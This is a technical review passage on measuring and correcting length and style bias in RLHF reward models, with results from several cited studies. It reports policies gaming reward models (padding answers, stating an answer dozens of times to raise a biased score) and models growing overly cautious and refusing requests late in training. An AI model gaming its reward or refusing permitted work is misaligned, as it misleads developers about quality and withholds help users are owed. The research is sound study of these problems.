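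Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a variable through which the choice of model affects the judge's verdict but shouldn't. Adjusting for length also removes any quality difference correlated with it. A developer could exploit this by truncating the model's answers to instructions it handles badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to length and correct for them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data clearly support a larger one.

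A human study by Hu and colleagues roughly measures the over-correction. People compared three kinds of GPT-4 answers with the usual baseline answers, and then with baseline answers in the same 200-word length range.

| GPT-4 told to be | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, usual baseline | Human win rate, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
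| Detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rates with human choices against the usual baseline, find gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points, and conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But a length-controlled win rate is an estimate for answers of equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with the last column, which shows human choices between answers of similar length. The gaps then shrink to 6, 2 and 10 points. For the answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical, the length-controlled win rate is still about 10 points below the human one, which is consistent with over-correction.

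The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that the model must sometimes write answers about as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where overlap is missing. An adjustment to a reward model has the same weakness. If every long answer in the sample is good and every short one is bad, we can't tell from the sample how the reward model scores good short answers.

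### Why preference data cannot identify the bias

In the worked example, a quality slope of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3 give a score of 0.8L + e. A slope of 0.8 with no bias gives the same score, and so does a slope of zero with a bias of 0.8. If annotators choose according to that score, all three combinations predict the same choices on every pair. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8 but wouldn't show how much of it is bias.

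Some methods appear to get around this, but they rely on assumptions. Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if only its length changed. Checking this directly would take two versions of an answer with the same content and different lengths, and they note how hard it is to turn a given response of length 100 into one of length 50. Their method instead pushes the reward model towards scores that are statistically independent of length.

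They acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a reward model adds a point for long answers and subtracts one for short answers on half of all prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. Over the whole dataset, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores, yet length changes the score on every prompt. Independence is also necessary only if their causal diagram is right. If difficult questions need both more words and more substance, an unbiased reward will depend statistically on length, and the method will penalise that dependence.

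Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can recover the unbiased factors behind an answer under certain conditions. One theorem covers cases where the developer can measure the suspect feature, such as length. But it defines the unbiased factors as those independent of that feature, so thoroughness counts as spurious if it varies with length.

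Their other theorem uses differences between annotators and doesn't require measuring the feature. If every annotator responds to all the factors that really matter, and no spurious factor influences every annotator, then the factors they share are the unbiased ones. In principle, a single annotator who doesn't care about length for its own sake could reveal the bias. But Ng and colleagues note that if everyone in the pool favours long answers, that preference can't be distinguished from a legitimate one.

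### What can identify it

Rewriting an answer without changing its content measures the bias directly. In the worked example, padding an answer this way by one unit of length would raise its score by 0.3, so the penalty should be 0.3 per unit. Padding may also make an answer worse, as it did when Hu and colleagues pasted answers three times over. If people judged that the padding lowered quality by 0.1 while the score rose by 0.3, the right penalty would be 0.4. This is another reason rewrite tests need a human baseline.

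The regression can include quality if there are gold labels, which are trusted measurements of quality such as checked answers or careful expert grades. These labels need to have little noise and little length bias. If noise makes up half of the variation in grades that length doesn't predict, the regression in the worked example gives a length penalty of 0.55 instead of 0.3, which over-corrects. If the graders are otherwise accurate but favour length by 0.1, it gives a penalty of 0.2, which under-corrects.

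Gold labels also let a developer run a test, proposed by Lamparth and colleagues, to find out why a correction lowered true quality. The developer subtracts different fractions of the fitted slope, optimises a policy against each version, and measures the quality of its answers. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full adjustment went too far. If none does, the full adjustment removed real information about quality, and they conclude that a smaller correction won't help.

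Running this test at a fixed β can be misleading. In the worked example, the gain in quality would be 1.15/β with no correction, 1.00/β with a length penalty of 0.3 and 0.75/β with full adjustment. No correction looks best, even though a length penalty of 0.3 recovers quality exactly, because subtracting the length term also narrows the spread of the scores, so the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If the developer rescales each set of corrected scores to the original spread, which Lamparth and colleagues recommend as a default, the gains become 1.15/β, 1.18/β and 1.02/β, and the length penalty of 0.3 gives the largest gain.

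How much of the correlation between length and reward counts as bias depends partly on a value judgment about what extra length is worth to the reader. Sometimes the user makes that judgment, for example by asking for two sentences. Otherwise the developer can state a norm, such as that two equally correct answers to a yes-or-no question should get the same score whatever their length, and set the length penalty to satisfy it. Such a norm would help in an example from Hu and colleagues, where GPT-4 was asked whether a tweet was offensive and wrote around 600 words. The GPT-4 judge preferred this reply to a much shorter one, but people chose the shorter one.

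A norm taken from one group of annotators may not suit another. Lamparth and colleagues cite Findeis and colleagues, who compared two sets of human preferences. The rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

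## Adding an opposing term to the reward

An opposing reward term turns the developer's judgment about length into a single number. For a response y with L(y) tokens, the corrected reward is

corrected reward(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × L(y)

A positive λ penalizes length, and a negative λ rewards it. A negative λ might suit the newer reward models that score padded but correct solutions too low. The same form works for any feature a program can measure, such as the number of list items or, with a classifier, agreement with the user.

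The main attraction is that the subtraction is easy to implement. It takes one line of code and works with any finished reward model, including one that the developer can query but not retrain. Anyone who reads the training configuration can see how strong the correction is, and setting λ to zero removes it from the next run.

### Setting the size and shape

A value of λ means little until we know how widely the reward model's scores vary. If typical answers to a prompt differ by ten points on one reward model and by one point on another, the same λ is ten times as strong on the second. Singhal and colleagues therefore tied their PPO penalty to the spread of the scores:

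corrected reward = r + σ × (1 − L/N)

Here N is a length that answers shouldn't exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. If N is 200 tokens, every extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by half of σ.

With GRPO, a small length penalty has as much effect as a large one when the reward model gives every answer in a group the same score. This is because GRPO, in its usual form, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers get the same score and have 160, 180, 200 and 220 tokens. Without a penalty, training favours none of them. With a penalty of λ per token, the shortest answer's reward is 1.34 standard deviations above the average and the longest's is 1.34 below, whether λ is 0.01 or 10, because the division cancels λ.

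A linear penalty subtracts as much for the first hundred words as for the last hundred. The developer can instead penalize only the length beyond a limit L₀, by subtracting λ × max(0, L − L₀). In the earlier example, quality stopped rising at 300 words while the bias kept adding 0.3 to the reward per 100 words. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 words beyond 300 would remove the incentive to pad without penalizing shorter answers. But no single limit suits both a request for a date and a request for an essay.

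### Early penalties in PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried their penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three datasets. Training failed on two of them, general questions and technical questions, because the reward never rose. Penalties that applied only past a length limit failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally made training harder.

Training worked on the third dataset, which consists of dialogues. The penalised model's answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO and 59 before training. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred the penalised model's answers to those of ordinary PPO 44% of the time. They preferred the untrained model's answers to PPO's 37% of the time, so the penalised model kept part of PPO's gain. These judges may have favoured longer answers, in which case the 44% overstates the loss in quality.

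A simpler change did better on the general questions. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, with no length term, cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges preferred the result to ordinary PPO 49% of the time. On the other two datasets, they preferred it 46% and 41% of the time. Rescaling changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so a developer should check whether rescaling alone fixes the length before adding a new term.

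A length penalty also leaves the model free to exploit other flaws in the reward. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three newer models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tracked how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of its starting version. Under ordinary PPO, this win rate fell sharply late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end. The researchers attribute this to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution, where the model refuses requests it should answer. They show examples but don't compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty encouraged refusals or merely failed to prevent them. It may well have encouraged them, since a refusal can be very short.

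Miao and colleagues instead base the opposing term on the network's internal activity. They measure how much the total size of the activations shrinks across the language model's last layer, which they call energy loss, and penalise any change in it from the starting model. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time and the length-penalised ones 16% of the time; the rest were ties. The term seems to restrain more kinds of exploitation than a length penalty does. However, it lacks one of the main advantages of a length penalty, because it is hard to tell which behaviours it discourages.

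### A length term in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to subtract from, so the penalty has to go into the loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the change by subtracting α × L(y) from the reward in the usual objective. The formula for the optimised policy then contains r − αL in place of r. Solving it for the reward gives

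r(x, y) = β × log[policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + α × L(y) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing d for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × d + α × (L(winner) − L(loser)))

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign. Suppose α is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer. At the start of training d is zero, so the length term alone predicts the winner with 62% probability. That leaves less for the policy to learn, so the pair's gradient weight is 0.38, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Pairs in which the winner is shorter therefore have more influence on the policy.

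Park and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens versus 76 in the dialogues, 38 versus 35 in the summaries), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, answer lengths were much closer to the starting model's.

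The effect on quality is less certain. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the dataset. The penalty slightly raised the win rate for dialogue and slightly lowered it for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers, the standard error of a win rate is about three percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop of several points. Lamparth and colleagues include the penalty among the published corrections where quality fell in at least one reported setting.

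Comparing models at equal answer length gives stronger evidence for the penalty. A developer can also shorten DPO's answers by raising β, but this keeps the policy closer to the reference policy in every respect. Penalised models with a low β wrote answers about as long as those from unpenalised models with β at 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. The penalty evidently limited length while letting the policy improve in other ways.

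The course of training supports the same conclusion. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the data), when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

The penalty did not remove the length bias everywhere, though, and a check on the dataset alone would have missed what remained. On the dataset's answers, the reward implied by the trained policy had little correlation with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation was negative. On answers that the policies wrote themselves, length still explained 30–46% of the variation in that reward.

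A related method changes how DPO calculates the probability of an answer. That calculation adds up one term per token, so longer answers have more terms. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of the extra length and reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

### A GRPO experiment with three strengths

The most detailed test of side effects is the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Llama-based 8B Skywork reward model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At each strength, they trained four models with different random seeds for 600 steps and cut off training answers at 256 tokens.

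They then measured answer length on new prompts and accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU (multiple-choice) and one from TriviaQA (free-form). On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between this stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5.

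| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or calibration, so the penalty caused the damage to both at λ = 8. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the λ = 8 run a success. How often the model abandoned correct answers when a user objected didn't change significantly.

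Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedging. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so the penalty subtracts 0.72 points for it at λ = 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of that size corresponds to people preferring the version without the hedge 67% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already tend to score hedged correct answers lower, so the penalty adds to an existing bias.

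This plausibly explains the higher confidence but not the lower accuracy, because dropping a hedge makes an answer sound surer without making it wrong. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from λ = 0 to λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't directly test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. Nor did they count how often the models declined to answer, which would lower accuracy too, though they think more refusals are an unlikely explanation.

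The penalty was also severe for this reward model. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer has to score eight points higher to earn the same total reward, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.97%. For comparison, adding invented details raised the same reward model's score by about 2.5 points in the audit described earlier. There was also little length bias to correct. The reward model already scored padded maths solutions too low, and training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens (the 256-token limit may have restricted the increase). At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's.

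The experiment shows what can happen when a developer penalises length too heavily, but a moderate penalty on a reward model with a real length bias might not have the same effect. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. With four seeds, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

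An ordinary length penalty gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong answer, so a model that is likely to fail earns more reward by stopping early. When a program can check the answers, the developer can avoid this by applying the length term only to correct answers.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a length term to the reward for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For each question, the shortest correct response gets the largest length reward and the longest correct response gets a small minimum. For example, with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2, correct responses of 400, 600 and 800 tokens would get 1, 0.6 and 0.2. An incorrect response gets no length reward, however short it is.

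Measuring length relative to the other correct responses lets hard questions have longer answers than easy ones. It can also magnify trivial differences, as GRPO's rescaling does. If the only two correct responses have 400 and 404 tokens, their rewards are 1 and 0.2.

Han and colleagues also cut some responses short during training and prompted the model to answer from its partial reasoning, because reasoning models seldom write short responses on their own. The useful comparison is with DAPO, the reinforcement learning method they built on, without these two changes. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

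| Model | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 61.1% | 3,822 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO with both changes | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 74.5% | 4,026 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 76.0% | 3,405 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO with both changes | 75.2% | 2,999 |

The smaller model's responses were 29% shorter than DAPO's and more accurate, while the larger model's were 12% shorter and slightly less accurate. This is a better tradeoff than in the GRPO experiment, but the two tests measured different things. Han and colleagues reported only accuracy and length, so their results wouldn't show a rise in overconfidence.

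The approach also needs a way to tell which answers are correct. Without one, a developer would have to treat any answer that the reward model scores highly enough as correct, which would reintroduce the model's bias.

### A sweep of correction strength

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tried both a threshold and a range of correction strengths. They took a critic, the second network in PPO, which had learned from automatically checked maths answers to predict whether a response would turn out correct. They froze it and used its score as the reward while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model further. The critic was biased towards short responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, its score had a correlation of −0.43 with length, so the correction had to add reward for length.

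They estimated the bias as a curve by measuring how the score changed with length separately for correct and incorrect responses, then averaging the two. This resembles the previous section's regression that includes quality, which should isolate the bias. Of four runs, one applied no correction, one applied the curve up to 2,828 tokens, one applied it up to 3,558 tokens, and one applied all of it. The two runs that used part of the curve held the correction constant for longer responses.

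Li and colleagues calculate the correction's strength in each run by dividing its spread among responses to a problem by the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. On this scale, the full curve has a strength of 56%. They measure accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times.

| Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
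|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Response length closely tracked the strength of the correction. The model exploited the critic's preference for short responses when there was no correction, but with the full correction curve its responses grew longer until 97% of them hit the training limit of 5,120 tokens.

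Accuracy is harder to interpret. The model started at 21.2%, and ordinary PPO with an answer checker peaked at 25.0% and ended at 21.7%. The best result from many noisy evaluations always looks somewhat too good, so the first three peaks are weak evidence. The full correction reached a clearly higher peak but then lost 13 points. The 16% run kept its length nearly steady and had the best final accuracy. However, the runs stopped at different times, so their final figures aren't strictly comparable.

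The full curve was designed to isolate the bias, but it over-corrected. One likely reason is that the bias differed between correct and incorrect responses, so an average curve fitted neither group. After a similar correction in the main experiments, score still correlated with length, at −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones. A model that was getting a problem wrong could therefore raise its reward by writing more. In the full-curve run, the number of times a response stated its answer rose from about 2 to 68.

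Li and colleagues prevented this with a pass-or-fail reward. Any response whose corrected score passed a threshold got 1 and the rest got 0, so raising a passing score further brought no extra reward. Response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps. Late in training, accuracy averaged 22.1%, compared with 22.5% for PPO with an answer checker. The threshold alone wasn't enough. In a run without the length correction, responses shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about four points. These results come from one small model on maths problems and a critic trained on checked answers, so they may not apply to reward models trained on human preferences.

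### Choosing the strength

A developer should choose the strength by its effect on quality, not by whether the correlation between score and length reaches zero. A sensible procedure is:

1. Use controlled rewrites, with a human baseline, to find a starting value for λ.
2. Collect gold labels to measure quality, and don't rely on multiple-choice questions alone, since they missed the damage in the GRPO experiment.
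3. Try several strengths, including zero, half the starting value and double it. Best-of-N gives a cheap first comparison, and short training runs with several seeds can test the most promising values. Rescale each set of corrected scores to the original spread, as before.
4. Measure quality on the answers that each optimised policy writes, at several points during training. Stop increasing the strength where quality peaks, and prefer the weaker of two penalties that the data can't separate.
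5. Compare confidence, refusals and factual accuracy with the run at λ = 0.
6. Test the chosen model on new prompts, because picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates its quality.

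## Adjusting the scores of a finished reward model

A developer can estimate the correction from the reward model itself instead of choosing λ by hand. Two approaches do this without retraining. The first subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. It needs only the scores, so it works even when the developer can query the reward model but can't access its weights. The second requires access to the weights, because it finds where the network represents length and removes that part of its activity.

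### Subtracting what length predicts

An early example is ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that rates each answer on several qualities and combines the ratings. Its developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. They chose the multiple that brought the adjusted rating's rank correlation with verbosity (a measure of how similarly the two ratings order the answers) to zero.

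Huang and colleagues fit a curve instead of a single coefficient. They treat the score as the sum of the reward an answer deserves and a bias that depends only on length. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score a batch of answers and record the length of each in characters.
2. To predict the score at a given length, take the answers closest to that length (the nearest third of the batch, say), give the closest ones the most weight, and fit a straight line through them.
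3. Refit several times, giving less weight to answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores can't bend the curve.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual score.

Suppose a 1,200-character answer scores 2.6 and a 600-character answer scores 2.0, while the curve predicts 2.3 and 1.5 for those lengths. The longer answer leads by 0.6, but length alone predicts a lead of 0.8, so after the correction the shorter answer leads by 0.2.

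The method assumes that the bias changes gradually with length and that the batch contains enough answers of every length, which are both usually reasonable assumptions. It also assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. Where that is false, full adjustment removes too much or too little. The developer can control this to some extent by multiplying the prediction by a strength setting, γ, before subtracting it. In the earlier worked example, length predicted 0.8 per unit but only 0.3 of that was bias, so the right γ would be 0.375.

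Lamparth and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues found the best accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, at a γ of about 1.4. If the relationship is roughly linear, a best value above 1 suggests that the longer answers on RewardBench are slightly worse than the shorter ones. That setting is unsuitable for prompts where extra length helps.

At full strength, the regression raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of about three points across 33 reward models, compared with a little over two for a fixed length penalty. Five of the models became less accurate, the worst by about one point. The average absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve on the same answers they then tested. This is legitimate because they used no labels, but a developer who fits the curve on one set of prompts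 and applies it to another may see smaller gains.

The curve's main advantage over a fixed penalty is that it adapts to each reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues told five language models to answer normally, in detail or concisely, and measured how much the instruction changed the models' win rates under different reward models. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, their index of this variation was 37.8% under a penalty of 0.001 per character and 11.8% under the regression. The method can also handle other countable features. Adjusting for Markdown features such as lists raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points.

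They also used the corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO. In one run with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 41.0% with the original labels, 48.4% with a fixed penalty and 50.5% with the regression. The fixed penalty, which is the simpler method, produced most of the gain.

### Signs of over-correction

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that the same regression can overcorrect. They applied it to two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and the larger, Llama-based FsfairX, and tested them on RM-Bench. In that benchmark's hard split, the wrong answers have the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on the hard split as on the easy one.

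| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Easy minus hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | +41.0 | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | +32.8 | 68.9% |
| GRM | Local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | +2.6 | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | +38.6 | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | +22.8 | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 | 71.3% |

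For GRM, the regression nearly closed the gap and slightly raised overall accuracy. For FsfairX, it replaced a strong preference for rich style with a weaker preference for plain style, and overall accuracy didn't improve. This may be because the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. The assumption about quality is unlikely to be the cause, because RM-Bench pairs every style with right and wrong answers equally often.

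The preference labels show the same pattern. When FsfairX labelled pairs of answers to the same prompt, it chose the longer one 63.2% of the time before the correction and 41.7% afterwards. For GRM, the share fell only slightly, from 54.9% to 52.7%.

Shinoda and colleagues then trained language models on these labels. For Gemma 2 9B with FsfairX, the regression raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%. Answers also shrank from 1,931 characters to 1,522. For Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate rose by the same amount, while the ordinary win rate fell less, from 49.7% to 47.1%. The GPT-4 judge tends to favour long answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in ordinary win rate reflects worse answers. Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points for both models,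 so any loss of quality was probably small.

### Removing a direction inside the network

A word count is a crude measure of padding, because it treats a long proof and a rambling one alike. Fein and colleagues instead look for a direction in the reward model's own activations. Just before it outputs a score, the network represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, a vector h. The researchers collect h for verbose correct solutions and for concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. They then subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

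p = (average h of verbose answers − average h of concise answers) / length of that difference

This is a difference-of-means probe. The dot product p·h says how far a new answer lies along the verbosity direction. The correction removes that component before the network computes the score:

corrected h = h − α × (p·h) × p

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the component completely. To correct several biases, the researchers make the probe directions perpendicular to one another and remove the component along each in turn.

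In many reward models the last layer is linear, so the score is w·h plus a constant, where w is a fixed vector of weights. Substituting the corrected h gives

corrected score = r − α × (w·p) × (p·h)

The result is another subtraction from the score, with p·h in place of the word count and w·p in place of λ. When the reward model rewards verbosity, w·p is positive and the correction lowers the scores of verbose answers. Several newer models penalise verbosity instead, which makes w·p negative, so the correction raises those scores.

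The average score gap between the verbose and concise examples is proportional to w·p, and the correction multiplies this gap by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives both groups the same average score, so full removal relies on the assumption that they are equally good on average. This is plausible when the verbose examples are padded versions of the concise ones, but less so when the examples also differ in content.

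Fein and colleagues tested the probe on the verbosity experiment described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after they removed the probe direction at α = 1.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
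| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The Allen AI model recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost to padding, and its accuracy on concise solutions didn't fall. The Llama-based Skywork model recovered only 2 of the 7.5 points it had lost. The adjustment removed DeBERTa's bias but left its accuracy slightly below chance.

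The direction also transferred to RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied than school maths problems. Removing it cut DeBERTa's pooled rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. The Allen AI model undervalues long answers, so the correction should raise its correlation, which rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the Allen AI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the average loss is within an acceptable margin, but they set that margin at a generous five points.

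Removing one direction from a reward model's activations doesn't always remove all the information about length. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell verbose answers from concise ones using the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. For the Allen AI model, the score for separating the two groups fell from 0.996 with the first classifier to 0.509 with the second, where 0.5 is guessing. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770.

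Results for answer position were also uneven. On multiple-choice maths questions, the correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left the Llama-based Skywork model's at about 7.6. The method failed for agreement with the user, because the probe couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing the helpful kind.

### Hedging

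Hedging suits the probe well because a developer can add or remove a hedge without changing anything else. Fein and colleagues built the direction from pairs such as "The answer is 42" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered its win rate against a plainly stated wrong answer by 9.4 percentage points (DeBERTa) to 30.6 points (the smallest Skywork model). Afterwards, the penalty was between −1.5 and 1.8 points for the four newer models. DeBERTa's was −3.6 points, a slight over-correction.

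A reward model should score a correct answer higher when it is stated directly and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, rather than treat the two styles alike. The correction moved the models part of the way towards this. On MMLU, the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model originally gave the direct version of the correct answer the higher score almost every time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the correction removed the general penalty on hedging, it did so 69.6% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 49.7% of the time on the others.

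On RewardBench 2, the correction left average accuracy unchanged at 70.1%. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty the answers expressed in 257 pairs where the correction had reversed the reward model's choice. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 out of 10, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40. The probe evidently detected hedging in general, not just one stock phrase.

The correction can also greatly shrink the scores. For one of the Skywork models, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but reinforcement learning does, so here too the developer should rescale them before comparing policies.

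### How strength changes the result

The clearest evidence of over-correction comes from a related experiment on stated confidence. For each question, Fein and colleagues recorded whether the reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored best. A well-calibrated reward model should favour high confidence mainly on questions it gets right. The table shows the rank correlation between the favoured level and correctness after the researchers removed the three levels' directions at different strengths.

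| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For the Qwen-based 8B model, fully removing the average preference for high confidence (α = 1) doubled the correlation, but α = 1.5 eliminated it. The formula suggests that this happens because the preference is multiplied by 1 − α, which is −0.5 at α = 1.5, so it becomes a preference for low confidence half as strong as the original. If that preference outweighs everything else, the favoured confidence level no longer depends on whether the model can answer correctly.

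The two Llama-based models did best at half strength and lost more than half of their original correlation at full strength. They started out better calibrated, so the directions probably carried real information about correctness as well as bias. A developer who used α = 1 by default would have greatly improved one model and damaged another of the same size. Developers can't determine the right strength from the activations. They need questions with known answers, and preferably a second set to confirm the choice, since Fein and colleagues reported results on the same data they used to compare strengths.

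### Editing individual neurons and features

A probe direction usually mixes many neurons, so removing it may disturb other things those neurons represent. Some methods, such as SteerRM, try to edit more selectively. SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then adjusts the features associated with the bias.

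Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, changes the activations of individual neurons throughout the network. It covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature on 500 examples from RewardBench, then select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace the activations of those neurons with their median values over the 500 examples.

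They justify this in causal terms. An answer can affect the score through the selected neurons or by other routes. Fixing those neurons at the same values for every answer blocks the first route, and the remaining difference in score is the controlled direct effect. The argument holds only if the selected neurons carry the bias and little else. A correlation with length doesn't show this, since a neuron that responds to thorough explanations will also correlate with length.

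The method edited 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. Most of the neurons that tracked the five features were in early layers, which fits the idea that the network detects these features before it processes meaning.

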